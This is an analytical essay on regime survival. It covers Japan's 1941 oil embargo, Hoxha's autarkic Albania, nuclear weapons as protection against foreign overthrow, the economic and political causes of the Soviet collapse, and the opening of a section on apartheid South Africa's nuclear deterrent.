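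By then Japan had tried to secure raw materials by expansion. It had occupied Manchuria in 1931 and had been fighting a full-scale war in China since 1937. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets. American officials then refused to release the money for oil purchases, and the British and Dutch authorities also cut off their supplies. The conditions for restoring trade were likely to include withdrawal from China.

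Japan had stockpiled enough oil for about two years at most. Every month of delay would shrink the reserve while the American navy grew. Nagano Osami, chief of the navy's general staff, therefore argued that if there was to be a war, it should come soon. Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in December 1941 and captured the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies early the next year.

Japan had conquered territory with oil, but American submarines and aircraft sank the tankers carrying it home, and by early 1945 almost none was reaching Japan. The navy kept ships in port, the air force cut pilot training, and the government had civilians dig up pine roots to make aviation fuel. Japan surrendered in August 1945. The American occupation kept the emperor on the throne but dismantled the military-led regime and gave the country a new constitution.

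The embargo was compellence, since the United States wanted Japan to give up territory it had already taken. It failed because Japan's leaders preferred a war they might lose to a retreat they considered humiliating. Oil made up a small part of Japan's total spending, but the army and navy could not function without it. Japan's stockpile gave its leaders a reserve but also a deadline, because it ran down at a known rate.

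### Hoxha's Albania

Enver Hoxha, the communist leader who ruled Albania from 1944 until his death in 1985, came closer than either to running a closed economy in peacetime. Albania at first relied on Yugoslavia, then on the Soviet Union and then on China for credit, machinery and experts, but it quarrelled with them in 1948, 1961 and 1978 respectively. The constitution of 1976 banned foreign loans and foreign investment, and the country had no patron left after China withdrew its aid two years later.

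Albania exported chromium ore and electricity, produced its own oil, and announced in 1976 that it could grow all the grain it needed. But it never stopped trading, because it still needed foreign machinery, spare parts and some industrial materials. It couldn't borrow, so it could buy only as much as its exports paid for. Equipment from the Soviet and Chinese years wore out, and factories struggled to replace it.

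Self-sufficiency left Albania the poorest country in Europe. Private citizens could not own cars, and by the 1980s the economy had almost stopped growing. The armed forces relied on ageing Soviet and Chinese weapons and had few spare parts for them. The government used large amounts of concrete and steel to build at least 170,000 bunkers in a country of fewer than three million people. The bunkers could have made an occupation slow and bloody, but they could not substitute for modern aircraft.

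No foreign state invaded Hoxha's Albania. Britain and the United States tried to overthrow him between 1949 and 1953 by landing and parachuting in small groups of exiles, but the security forces caught or killed most of them. After that, no outside power had a strong enough reason to try again. Hoxha suppressed domestic opposition by repeatedly purging his colleagues, sending thousands of people to prison camps and making it a serious crime to leave the country.

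The regime lasted about six years after Hoxha's death. It gave way to multi-party elections in 1991, after communist governments had fallen across eastern Europe, and amid strikes, food shortages and an exodus of refugees. Decades of poverty had left it with little to offer Albanians once they feared it less. But they had endured scarcity for years without a successful revolt, so the timing of the regime's fall suggests that the example of neighbouring countries mattered as much as scarcity did.

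### Peacetime survival and military weakness

Other isolated regimes survived, as Albania's did. The Tokugawa shogunate kept Japan almost closed for more than two centuries. In Spain, Francisco Franco pursued autarky after winning the civil war in 1939. Income per person did not return to its pre-war level until the 1950s, and the government abandoned the policy in 1959, but Franco stayed in power until he died in 1975. In peacetime, then, a regime that controls its population can usually survive with little trade, though its economy grows more slowly and its armed forces have older or fewer weapons.

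None of these countries was completely self-sufficient, and size alone would not have made them so. Even the Soviet Union, with far greater resources, bought grain and machinery abroad. For a modern regime, the missing input might be advanced chips instead of oil. AI and robots would have to supply the particular goods that a country cannot replace, not just raise total output.

War made the shortages much more dangerous for Germany and Japan, because their fleets, aircraft and armies used fuel faster than either country could make it. Deterring an invasion with nuclear weapons takes far less fuel than fighting one with a large conventional force. If deterrence works, a regime could be short of oil, as Germany and Japan were, and still be safe from conquest.

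## Nuclear weapons as protection against foreign overthrow, 1945 to 2026

Winter-Levy pointed out that a nuclear-armed government will take greater risks to survive than to win a lesser dispute. Cold War strategists explained why this makes its nuclear threats most credible against an enemy that wants to overthrow it.

### Why the threat is most credible when survival is at stake

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that a government can use a threat that would be suicidal to carry out. It can keep up a confrontation that might get out of hand and wait for its opponent to find the risk intolerable, without having to promise to start a nuclear war. The side with more at stake can usually wait longer.

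Suppose a government would lose S by backing down and N in a nuclear war. If it expects the opponent to give way eventually unless war breaks out first, it does better to stand firm as long as the chance of war is below S/N. A foreign power that wants to replace a hostile government might lose a hundredth as much by giving up as it would in a nuclear war, in which case it should give up once the risk passes 1%. For rulers who expect to lose power, and perhaps their lives, if they back down, S is almost as large as N, so they might accept nearly any risk. In a quarrel over a border village, S is small for both sides, and neither has a clear advantage.

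The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that when two states can destroy each other, the one defending what it already has usually shows more resolve. Kenneth Waltz went further in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), arguing that even a weak state with a small arsenal could deter a great power from threatening its existence, because the attacker could never be sure of destroying every weapon.

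All three wrote mainly about states, but the argument applies at least as well to regimes. Most citizens might prefer a foreign-backed government to a nuclear war, but the rulers control the weapons, and they have the most to lose from a change of government. One weakness in the argument is that the officers who would have to launch the missiles could refuse, since they may expect to do well under a new government.

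*Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) lists the survival of a state or regime among the reasons a leader might use nuclear weapons first. It also reports that in 2022 American agencies saw a 50% chance that Russia would use them if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. Rose Gottemoeller, a former NATO official, believed that President Vladimir Putin was prepared for a nuclear strike that year, according to *Putin was talked out of using nuclear weapon against Ukraine* (The Irish Times, 2026). Nobody can verify such estimates, but they suggest that Western officials took the danger seriously even when the Russian government's survival was not directly at stake.

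This protection is itself dangerous, since a nuclear war would probably destroy the regime too. Bunn points out that even a yearly risk of one in a thousand adds up to almost 10% over a century.

### The dangerous years before a deterrent exists

A state building its first bomb gives its enemies a reason to attack before it can retaliate with nuclear weapons. China was in this position in 1963 and 1964, when the United States debated attacking the Chinese nuclear programme. Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified records to reconstruct that debate in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*.

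In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, President John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". That April the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military commanders, listed ways to put pressure on China, from diplomacy and propaganda through sabotage, blockade and bombing to the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But they warned that China might retaliate, and thought force would work much better with Soviet approval. In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

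American officials then considered acting without him. In December, the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing, but it required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to such distant places without being shot down.

In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against a strike on China's nuclear facilities. The United States might not know where all the targets were, and destroying the known ones would delay a Chinese bomb by perhaps four or five years. China could hit back at Taiwan or at American bases in Asia. He also doubted that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power enough to justify these risks. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson agreed with his advisers that it was better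 to let China test a bomb than to attack alone and unprovoked. China carried out the test on 16 October.

The planner was right to doubt the targets. American analysts expected a plutonium bomb and paid close attention to a supposed reactor at Baotou, but the bomb used enriched uranium, which a plant at Lanzhou had been producing since January. The study had described that plant as unfinished and said it might be impossible to complete. A raid on Baotou alone would have left the Lanzhou plant intact.

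China thus survived its most exposed years without a nuclear deterrent, and the United States held back for other reasons, including poor intelligence, a coming election and Soviet indifference. By contrast, foreign aircraft bombed nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran. American officials did, however, expect a bomb to make China safer. A State Department study from October 1963, published by the National Security Archive, said that a Chinese bomb would have "direct military value" in deterring attacks on Chinese territory.

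A country is still in danger after its first nuclear test, because it may have no way to deliver a bomb to its enemy. China first tested a bomb in October 1964. Later that month Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, asked the United States for the means to destroy China's nuclear sites, according to a cable in Burr and Richelson's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001). By 1969 China had exploded several bombs but still had few missiles or aircraft to carry them. That August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites.

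### What the counts of foreign overthrow show

Foreign powers removed 120 leaders between 1816 and 2011, according to Alexander Downes's count, as cited in the encyclopedia entry *Regime change*. None of those leaders governed a country with nuclear weapons at the time.

That count leaves out most failures. *Covert Regime Change* (O'Rourke 2018) uses declassified documents to list American attempts at regime change between 1947 and 1989, whether or not they worked. There were 64 covert attempts and six overt ones. American-backed forces took power in 25 of the covert cases (39%) and four of the overt ones.

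The Soviet Union and, after 1964, China were the only nuclear-armed states whose governments the United States tried to overthrow. It supported dissidents and separatists inside the Soviet Union in the 1950s and kept up covert efforts against China until 1968. All of these efforts failed, and the United States never openly sent its own forces to overthrow either government.

Nuclear weapons do not explain the covert failures well. Similar operations failed in Albania, Bulgaria, Poland and other communist countries in eastern Europe that had no nuclear weapons of their own, although most had Soviet protection. O'Rourke's figures suggest that operations failed because the people the United States was helping were weak. Armed dissidents overthrew their governments in only four of 35 attempts, while military coups succeeded in nine of 13. A regime with loyal officers and an effective secret police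 was hard to overthrow covertly, whether or not it had nuclear weapons.

Soviet nuclear weapons also did not stop the United States from trying. In a 2021 roundtable on the book, *Roundtable 13-3*, Rovner, Grauer and colleagues puzzled over why American leaders persisted with a method that usually failed. Rovner suggested that leaders may attempt operations that are unlikely to succeed if they can deny responsibility. But in more than 70% of the American interventions, someone publicly accused the United States of interfering at the time. The Soviet Union knew about many of the operations on its territory and still did not threaten nuclear war over them, presumably because its police could deal with a few parachutists.

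### Threats and wars

The evidence suggests that a nuclear-armed rival would seldom succeed if it ordered a regime to step down. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) examined more than 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001 that were meant to make another state do something, and found that nuclear states were no more likely than others to get their way. They argue that this is because nuclear weapons are little use for seizing disputed territory, and using them as punishment would do the attacker too much harm.

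According to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their later book, threats by nuclear states succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 32% for other states. When the challenger had nuclear weapons and its target had none, the rate was 16%. More recently, American nuclear weapons did not make Iran give in during either of two wars (Inkstick, *Why Didn't US Nukes Force Iran to Capitulate*, 2026).

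Success rates can mislead, however, because strong states may ask for more. In an example from the political science blog Duck of Minerva, strong states demand 90% of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30%, and both succeed half the time, so the strong states gain three times as much. Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, add that a state which expects to lose a nuclear crisis can often avoid it by conceding early. The crises that occur are therefore mostly between well-matched opponents, and their results are weak evidence of what nuclear weapons are worth. Downes and Glaser expect a large nuclear advantage to help more when the threat comes as a surprise. An earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), puts the overall success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%.

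Researchers also disagree about whether nuclear weapons prevent wars. Earlier work had suggested that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight each other in a war than two states without nuclear weapons. That figure is suspect because some statistical methods produce absurdly low estimates of risk when a small group of countries has had almost no wars. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used methods they considered more suitable and found no significant reduction in war between nuclear-armed pairs. Where only one state had nuclear weapons, they found that low-level conflict was more common but war was not. They think this is because states take on wider interests once they have nuclear weapons.

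That result is also disputed. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden* reanalyses the same evidence and objects to pooling every possible pair of countries, because the pairs differ in too many other ways. With methods that account for these differences, the evidence that nuclear weapons encourage aggression weakens, and a deterrent effect appears.

Nuclear rivals may fight through others instead of directly. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict. This fits the stability-instability paradox, the idea that lesser violence becomes safer when both sides expect nuclear weapons to prevent a full-scale war. Goldsmith (2021) tested the paradox on India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States, and found only limited support for it. The test compared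 each pair's level of conflict with an estimate of what it would have been without nuclear weapons, based on a weighted mix of other pairs.

None of these studies measures regime survival directly. A border skirmish and an invasion can both count as conflict, though only the invasion is likely to end a government.

### Few nuclear states, most of them already strong

Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, and most of them would have been hard to conquer anyway. Research by Downes and Jonathan Monten, summarised by the Belfer Center at Harvard, found that weak or poor states are the most vulnerable to foreign-imposed regime change. The United States, the Soviet Union and China were neither weak nor easy to occupy. Comparing them with Grenada or Panama would greatly exaggerate how much their nuclear weapons protected them.

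A simple comparison could also make the bomb look less useful than it is, if the states that built it would otherwise have faced more attacks than average. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15* notes that ambitious states and states in dangerous surroundings are more likely to develop nuclear weapons. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all had powerful enemies.

How strongly this record suggests that nuclear weapons prevent foreign overthrow depends on the risk states would have faced without them. As a rough calculation, the ten states have possessed nuclear weapons for a combined 500 years or so. If each had faced a 1% yearly risk without the weapons, about five overthrows would be expected, and the chance of seeing none would be below 1%. The absence of overthrows would then be strong evidence that the weapons helped. But if the yearly risk was only 0.1%, the chance of seeing none would be about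 61%, even if the weapons had no effect.

### Attacks that nuclear weapons did not prevent

Nuclear-armed states have come under attack many times.

| Attack | What happened | What the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| China on the Soviet Union, 1969 | Chinese troops ambushed border guards on a disputed river island | To press a border claim and discourage Soviet pressure |
| Egypt and Syria on Israel, 1973 | Their armies invaded the Sinai and the Golan Heights | To recover land that Israel had occupied in 1967 |
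| Pakistan on India, 1999 | Pakistani troops occupied mountain posts near Kargil, in Kashmir | To gain ground and leverage in Kashmir |
| Ukraine on Russia, 2024–2025 | Ukrainian troops held part of the Kursk region for months | To draw away Russian forces and gain a bargaining chip |
| Ukraine on Russia, up to late 2026 | Drones and missiles hit targets deep inside the country | To weaken Russia's war effort |
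| India and Pakistan on each other, 2025 | Both sides used aircraft, missiles and drones | India to punish a militant attack in Kashmir, Pakistan to retaliate |

Parke (2026), in *Ukraine and Iran Wars Expose the Flaws in Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that such cases prove nuclear weapons have consistently failed to deter. Parke also cites Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and notes that Ukraine has attacked even Russia's nuclear bombers and early-warning systems. These cases do show that nuclear weapons do not protect a country from every attack. The attacks on early-warning systems are especially notable because states use these systems to detect an incoming nuclear strike.

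But none of the attackers tried to occupy the enemy's capital and install a new government. Ukraine held at most about 1,300 square kilometres around Kursk, less than 0.01% of Russia's territory. Ukraine's long-range strikes may even have helped the Russian government politically. Elbridge Colby, a senior American defence official, said in November 2026 that the strikes had probably hardened the Russian public's resolve, according to Meduza's *'Quite a stupid thing'* (2026). Germany's defence minister rejected the criticism.

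Nuclear weapons do not explain all of this restraint. Ukraine could not have captured Moscow even if Russia had lacked nuclear weapons, and Argentina could not have landed an army in England. Cases in which the attacker could have gone further are better evidence.

In 1971, before India or Pakistan had nuclear weapons, India invaded East Pakistan, which became Bangladesh, and Pakistan's military ruler resigned within days of the defeat. In 1999, a year after both countries had tested nuclear bombs, India fought to recover the posts near Kargil but forbade its aircraft to cross the line dividing Kashmir. In 2025 it carried out what Bunn describes as the deepest strikes in 50 years, but it did not invade. East Pakistan had also been unusually exposed, with Indian territory on three sides and the rest of Pakistan over 1,500 kilometres away, so nuclear weapons were not the only difference.

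NATO's response to the war in Ukraine supports the same conclusion. Its members' combined economies and air forces were far larger than Russia's, and they sent Ukraine huge amounts of weapons and money. But they refused to send their own armies to fight, and American leaders openly gave the risk of a world war as a reason.

As of 2026, no foreign power has conquered a nuclear-armed state or replaced its government by invasion. Future challengers might do so if they learned to find and destroy an arsenal first. Even without that ability, they can arm a regime's domestic opponents, cut off its trade or bomb its refineries, as foreign powers have already done to nuclear-armed states.

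## How the Soviet Union ended without being invaded, 1970 to 1991

When its communist regime ended in 1991, the Soviet Union had more nuclear weapons than any other country. The historian Vladislav Zubok notes in *Collapse* (2021) that it also had an army of four million, about 5,000 nuclear-armed missiles and the world's second-largest oil output. It produced its own coal, gas and most metals. By most estimates, its imports from the West were only 1–2% of its output. The simple formula for the cost of autarky, with a trade elasticity of 5, implies that losing all those imports would have cost less than 0.5% of national income.

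The Soviet Union looked safer from invasion or embargo than almost any other regime in history, yet the Communist Party lost power and the state broke up into 15 countries. The Soviet case therefore tests both premise 4 of the argument for immunity, which concerns falling behind, and the step from "impossible to overthrow from outside" to "permanent".

### Slower growth and the arms race

Soviet output grew by about 4% a year between 1969 and 1975 but only 2% between 1975 and 1985, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorbachev’s Economy*. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that slow growth did more harm in the Soviet Union than elsewhere, because its goods were so poor that much of each year's output replaced things that had worn out. By a CIA estimate that many economists consider too generous, the Soviet economy peaked relative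 to the American one in 1970, at 57% of its size. In the decade before 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one.

Nobody knows exactly how much of this output went to the armed forces. The official budget implied 2.8% of gross national product (GNP) in 1980, which Harrison (2003) calls a transparent lie in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* gave an early estimate of just under 8%. In the CIA's *Many Burdens of Defense*, switching from rouble to dollar prices alone raised the estimate from 8% to 11%. Rouble figures had to be treated with caution partly because conscripts earned far less than civilian workers, which made the army look cheap.

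Later estimates of Soviet military spending were higher. In the mid-1980s the CIA put it at 14% of GNP, compared with 7% for the United States. A 1988 newspaper article, *Report speculates on Soviet military spending*, gives estimates of 10–15% from a Stockholm peace research institute and 15–17% from the CIA. Brooks and Wohlforth prefer 15–20%, which they call at least four times the American level. If the CIA's 7% figure for the United States was right, their estimate is about two to three times the American level.

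Harrison describes a model in which a burden of this size could bring down a regime. National output, Y, has to cover three minimum needs:

D + I + C ≤ Y

D is enough military spending to deter the United States, I is enough investment to replace old machines, and C is enough consumption to keep people loyal and working. If American military spending grows with the American economy, and that economy grows faster than the Soviet one, D takes a rising share of Soviet output, Y, until Y can no longer cover all three. But the share rises slowly. If D starts at 15% of output and grows by 3% a year while output grows by 2%, its share reaches only about 18% after twenty years.

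Harrison doubts that the model explains the collapse. Countries can usually fall some way below such minimums without disaster, as Germany did during the Second World War. The timing is also wrong, because the Soviet economy began to collapse in 1990, after the leadership had started to scale back its military aims. Military spending did leave less for everyone else, but it does not explain a sudden crisis well.

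The Soviet Union also paid to keep its allies. Brooks and Wohlforth cite a Central Committee estimate that foreign aid alone took 2% of output in the early 1980s. The Soviet Union also supplied Eastern Europe with cheap oil and raw materials in exchange for machinery and consumer goods that would hardly have sold in the West.

### Grain, oil and debt

Yegor Gaidar, the economist who led Russia's market reforms in the early 1990s, thought grain and oil mattered more than weapons. In *The Soviet Collapse*, he writes that Stalin's seizure of peasant land ruined farm productivity for decades. From the late 1960s to the late 1980s, the state collected about 65 million tonnes of grain a year, while the urban population grew by some 80 million. Russia had been the world's largest grain exporter before the First World War, but the Soviet Union became the largest importer, buying more than Japan and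 China combined.

Foreign farmers wanted to be paid in hard currency, such as dollars, which they could spend anywhere. Few Western customers would buy Soviet machinery, so the Soviet Union earned this currency mainly by selling oil and gas. Oil output in Western Siberia rose twelvefold between 1970 and 1982. The premier, Aleksei Kosygin, used to telephone the head of the region's oil enterprise to ask for another three million tonnes of oil because the bread situation was so bad.

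So the low trade share understated how much the Soviet Union depended on imported grain. The United States tried to exploit this dependence by restricting grain sales in 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The restrictions had little effect because the Soviet Union could still pay Argentina and other countries for most of the grain it needed.

In September 1985 Saudi Arabia stopped limiting production to support the oil price, mainly because it was losing customers to other exporters. The price fell by more than half within a year. Gaidar puts the Soviet loss at about $20 billion a year. That is probably too high, since most Western estimates put the country's total earnings from oil sales to the West before the fall at less than $20 billion a year. The actual loss was still a very large share of the money available for imports.

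Gaidar describes three ways the leadership could have responded. It could have charged its allies hard currency for oil, which would have risked losing Eastern Europe. It could have cut food imports, or cut the military industries on which many cities depended. At first it borrowed instead, and its foreign debt roughly doubled between 1985 and 1990. In 1989 it tried to arrange a loan from 300 banks, but only five were willing to take part.

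From then on the Soviet Union had to ask Western governments for credit, and those governments could attach political conditions. Gaidar believed that without imported food the system would not have lasted a month. This seems exaggerated, because much of the imported grain fed livestock, so people would have lost meat before bread. Albania had survived years of scarcity under Hoxha, but he imprisoned his critics, and by 1989 the Soviet leadership was unwilling to do the same.

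### Technology and the comparison with the West

The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the communist countries through a joint committee, CoCom. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, the restrictions hurt the Soviet Union more in the 1980s because developing computers, electronics and aircraft had become so expensive that Western firms were sharing research and spreading production across many countries. Soviet factories had to make almost everything within the communist bloc. In 1987 the Soviet Union produced 51,000 personal computers, while the United States produced almost 8.7 million.

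Spying and buying individual machines could not close such a gap. The government therefore allowed foreign firms to invest in joint ventures in 1987, for the first time since the 1920s, and let them hold a majority share from the end of 1988. It also had reason to make foreign policy concessions, because Western governments were unlikely to relax their controls while the Cold War continued. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the country's senior soldier, told the American secretary of state in 1987 that the Soviet Union could not "continue to be isolated".

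Soviet leaders compared their country mainly with the United States, and they found it hard to interpret the comparison favorably. Records of Politburo meetings from the early 1980s, before the reforms began, contain many anxious remarks about the country's relative decline. Reformers wrote in their memoirs that learning how people lived in the West had shocked them. Even Valery Boldin, an official who later joined the plot against Gorbachev, blamed the country's technological weakness partly on its lack of access to world markets.

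### Gorbachev's reforms and the budget crisis

Mikhail Gorbachev became general secretary of the Communist Party, the most powerful post in the country, in March 1985. At first he changed little. He planned more military spending, tried to win the war in Afghanistan by escalating it, and expected the defence industries to revive the rest of the economy. By 1988 this approach had clearly failed, and he turned to more radical measures.

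State enterprises gained some freedom but still could not dismiss workers or set prices that covered their costs, according to an Independent Institute review of Stephen Kotkin's *Armageddon Averted*. New private businesses found they could make more money from the state than from shoppers. *Can Putin Survive?* (Zubok, 2022) describes how they sold valuable resources abroad for dollars while paying taxes in roubles. New commercial banks also ran up obligations that the central bank covered by printing money.

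| Year | Budget deficit (% of output) | Government debt at home (% of output) | New money printed (billion roubles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 2.4 | 20 | 3.9 |
| 1987 | 6.2 | 22 | 5.9 |
| 1988 | 8.8 | 36 | 11.7 |
| 1989 | 11 | 43 | 18.3 |
| 1990 | 14 | 55 | 28.4 |

The deficit and debt figures come from Brooks and Wohlforth, and those for printed money from Zubok. Because the state still fixed most prices, the extra roubles caused shortages faster than they raised prices. Low oil prices, falling vodka sales and the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster had already hurt the budget, but it worsened most after the 1988 reforms.

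Gorbachev also took the party out of the daily business of government. For decades its officials had settled disputes between factories, ministries and regions, and nothing comparable took their place. He allowed contested elections, and under his policy of glasnost, or openness, newspapers began to print things people had once been imprisoned for saying. He hoped these changes would produce a more humane socialism, but they also gave his opponents legal ways to organise.

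### Eastern Europe and the republics

The Soviet army put down revolts in East Germany, Hungary and Czechoslovakia between 1953 and 1968, but it did not intervene in 1989 when communist governments fell across Eastern Europe. Soviet leaders had already become reluctant to intervene by the Polish crisis of 1980, when Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, said that "the quota for our interventions abroad has been exhausted". Wohlforth attributes this reluctance to cost and thinks it was bound to be stronger in 1989, when money was much scarcer.

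Gaidar argues that Gorbachev was hoping for as much as $100 billion in Western credit and would have lost any chance of it by crushing demonstrations in Warsaw. Money was certainly one reason for his restraint, but he also seems to have disliked violence on principle. It is impossible to tell from 1989 alone which mattered more, since both were reasons not to use force.

The fall of the allied governments encouraged people inside the Soviet Union to demand independence too. In *Collapse from Inside-Out or Outside-In?*, a review of Zubok's *Collapse*, Beissinger (2023) stresses how quickly opinion changed. In 1987 hardly anyone could imagine Russia claiming sovereignty against the Soviet government, but in June 1990 the Russian legislature did so by 907 votes to 13. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Georgia, Armenia and Moldova were also openly trying to leave the Soviet Union.

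These claims soon reduced federal revenue. By Zubok's account, Russia and the other republics kept two thirds of what they owed the federal budget in 1990. Local communist officials, who had depended on Moscow for their careers, now had voters to please and began to present themselves as national leaders.

The government did sometimes use force. Troops killed more than a hundred people in Baku, the capital of Azerbaijan, in January 1990, and more than a dozen in Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania, a year later. After the violence in the Baltic republics, Western governments made clear that Gorbachev would lose the credits he wanted if he cracked down. Beissinger gives more weight to the Soviet elite, who were cautious bureaucrats and did not want to kill on the scale that Stalin had. The army also resented having to act as police.

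### The coup of August 1991

Gorbachev planned to sign a treaty on 20 August 1991 that would have turned the Soviet Union into a much looser association. Two days before the ceremony, a group that included KGB head Vladimir Kryuchkov and defence minister Dmitry Yazov confined him to his holiday villa in Crimea. On 19 August they sent tanks into Moscow.

The coup leaders controlled the army, the police and the nuclear arsenal. But according to *Russian history rhymes* (Zubok, 2022), Kryuchkov expected the sight of tanks to be enough. He did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, who called the coup criminal and gathered supporters at the Russian parliament. On the night of 20 August, elite troops prepared to storm the building. Three young men had died by the time Yazov, who had never wanted bloodshed, stopped the troops and ordered the army out of the city.

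The plotters also discovered the finance ministry had no hard currency left. Western leaders refused to recognise their government, and foreign banks would not lend to it. Gaidar asks how they would have fed the cities even if they had found a division willing to fire on the crowd. Zubok agrees that the lack of money frightened them, but believes Soviet power could have survived for some time if Yazov had been more ruthless. Nuclear missiles had no bearing on whether soldiers would shoot people in Moscow.

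Yeltsin banned the Communist Party in Russia, and Gorbachev returned to an office with little power. By then the regime had in effect ended, about four months before the state did. In November the foreign trade bank reported that the state had run out of money. On 8 December the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared that the Soviet Union no longer existed.

### Whether the system could have lasted longer

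Historians disagree about the Soviet collapse partly because they are explaining different things. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the Soviet Union gave up its contest with the West because the cost left it little choice. They point out that many hardliners accepted the retreat because they saw the same economic figures as the reformers. But they say they are not explaining the break-up of the country, which most of those hardliners opposed.

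City Journal's *Collapse of an Empire* reports that Gaidar tried to explain the whole collapse and considered it inevitable for economic reasons. He rejected the theory that President Ronald Reagan's arms build-up had caused it, and blamed an economy that could not adapt when the price of oil fell.

Kotkin disagrees with Gaidar about whether the collapse was inevitable. He described the Soviet Union in 1985 as "lethargically stable", with living standards that disappointed people but did not drive them to revolt. Schwarz (2002), reviewing Kotkin's book in *Armageddon Averted*, concludes from it that the leadership could have used its vast army and police to keep power, whatever the consequences. A student review, *Book Review*, reports Kotkin's view that the elite could have kept the system going for decades. Kotkin still thinks the outside world mattered. The regime had justified itself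 by promising a better society than capitalism could offer, so losing that competition gave Gorbachev his reason for reform.

Zubok places even more emphasis on Gorbachev's decisions. Chinese leaders faced discontent at about the same time and kept power by freeing the economy while using force against protesters. Beissinger replies that China was a poor model for the Soviet Union because about 80% of Chinese people lived in the countryside, many families still knew how to farm for themselves, and foreign investors wanted China's cheap labour. Beissinger also doubts that a financial crisis could break up a country by itself. Most of the 69 countries in a well-known study had suffered debt crises or runaway inflation since 1900, but fewer than 7% of these crises led to serious political instability.

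Some of this disagreement arises because the claims concern different years. Kotkin's case for survival is strongest for 1985, when the party still controlled the republics, the press and the police. Beissinger's claim that the union was beyond saving applies to early 1991, after Gorbachev had given up much of that control. A more repressive leader could probably have kept the regime in power through the 1990s, though with worse food and an increasingly outdated army, but would still have needed money. In *The Weakness of the Strongmen*, Kotkin (2026) argues that authoritarian regimes can survive with little or no growth but not without cash flow, which is closer to Gaidar's position than the earlier dispute might suggest.

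The Soviet collapse is therefore good evidence that a rival's success can lead to the end of a regime that nobody dares to invade. It is weaker evidence that falling behind must end such a regime, because the outcome depended heavily on how Soviet officials reacted. Most of the causes worked by changing what leaders, managers, soldiers or local officials were willing to do.

| Cause | Origin | Whether it worked through people the regime needed |
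|---|---|---|
| Arms race and the cost of allies | Mixed | Partly: it persuaded leaders to retreat, but also used up resources directly |
| Slowing growth | Internal | Partly: it reduced output and made officials doubt the system |
| Dependence on foreign grain | Mixed | Yes: leaders feared that hungry city dwellers would stop obeying |
| Fall in the oil price | External | Only indirectly, by cutting the money for food and other imports |
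| Foreign debt and loss of credit | Mixed | Partly: it made leaders more reluctant to use force |
| Western technology controls | External | Partly: they slowed industry and led officers and managers to accept concessions |
| Awareness that the West was richer | Mixed | Yes: members of the elite lost faith in their own system |
| Economic reforms and money printing | Internal | Yes: managers and bankers used their new freedom to take wealth from the state |
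| Loss of party control | Internal | Yes: officials no longer had to follow the party's orders |
| Fall of the Eastern European governments | Mixed | Yes: it encouraged citizens and officials in the republics to break away |
| The republics' claims to sovereignty | Internal | Yes: local officials withheld taxes and changed sides |
| Failure of the August coup | Mostly internal | Yes: the defence minister would not order troops to fire on the crowd |

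## How apartheid ended in a nuclear-armed South Africa, 1976 to 1994

South Africa, like the Soviet Union, built nuclear weapons, and its regime also ended in the early 1990s. The National Party had governed since 1948 through apartheid, a body of laws that classified people by race, restricted where they could live, and kept the Black majority out of national elections. By the late 1980s, only about one in seven South Africans was white. The party built nuclear bombs in secret, and it spent heavily on making arms and fuel at home because it expected foreign governments to cut off supplies of both. It began negotiating with its opponents in 1990 and lost the first election open to all adults in April 1994.

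### The nuclear programme

F.W. de Klerk, the last president under apartheid, revealed the nuclear programme after it had ended. In *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (De Klerk, 1993), he dated the decision to build a deterrent to 1974. The government feared Soviet expansion in southern Africa and expected no outside help if an enemy attacked. Soviet-backed Cuban troops began to build up in Angola in 1975. South Africa completed six of the seven bombs it planned. They were simple devices that fired one piece of enriched uranium into another, like the Hiroshima bomb.

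The government did not plan to use its nuclear weapons in battle. According to Stumpf (1995), who led the committee that dismantled them, it adopted a three-phase strategy in April 1978. At first it would neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb. If Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it might secretly tell the United States or another power. If nobody then stepped in to remove the threat, it would consider announcing the bomb or testing one underground. It never went beyond the first phase.

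This was a plan to frighten Western governments into helping, which is different from having a second-strike capability. Stumpf writes that South African leaders expected massive international retaliation if they used a bomb offensively.

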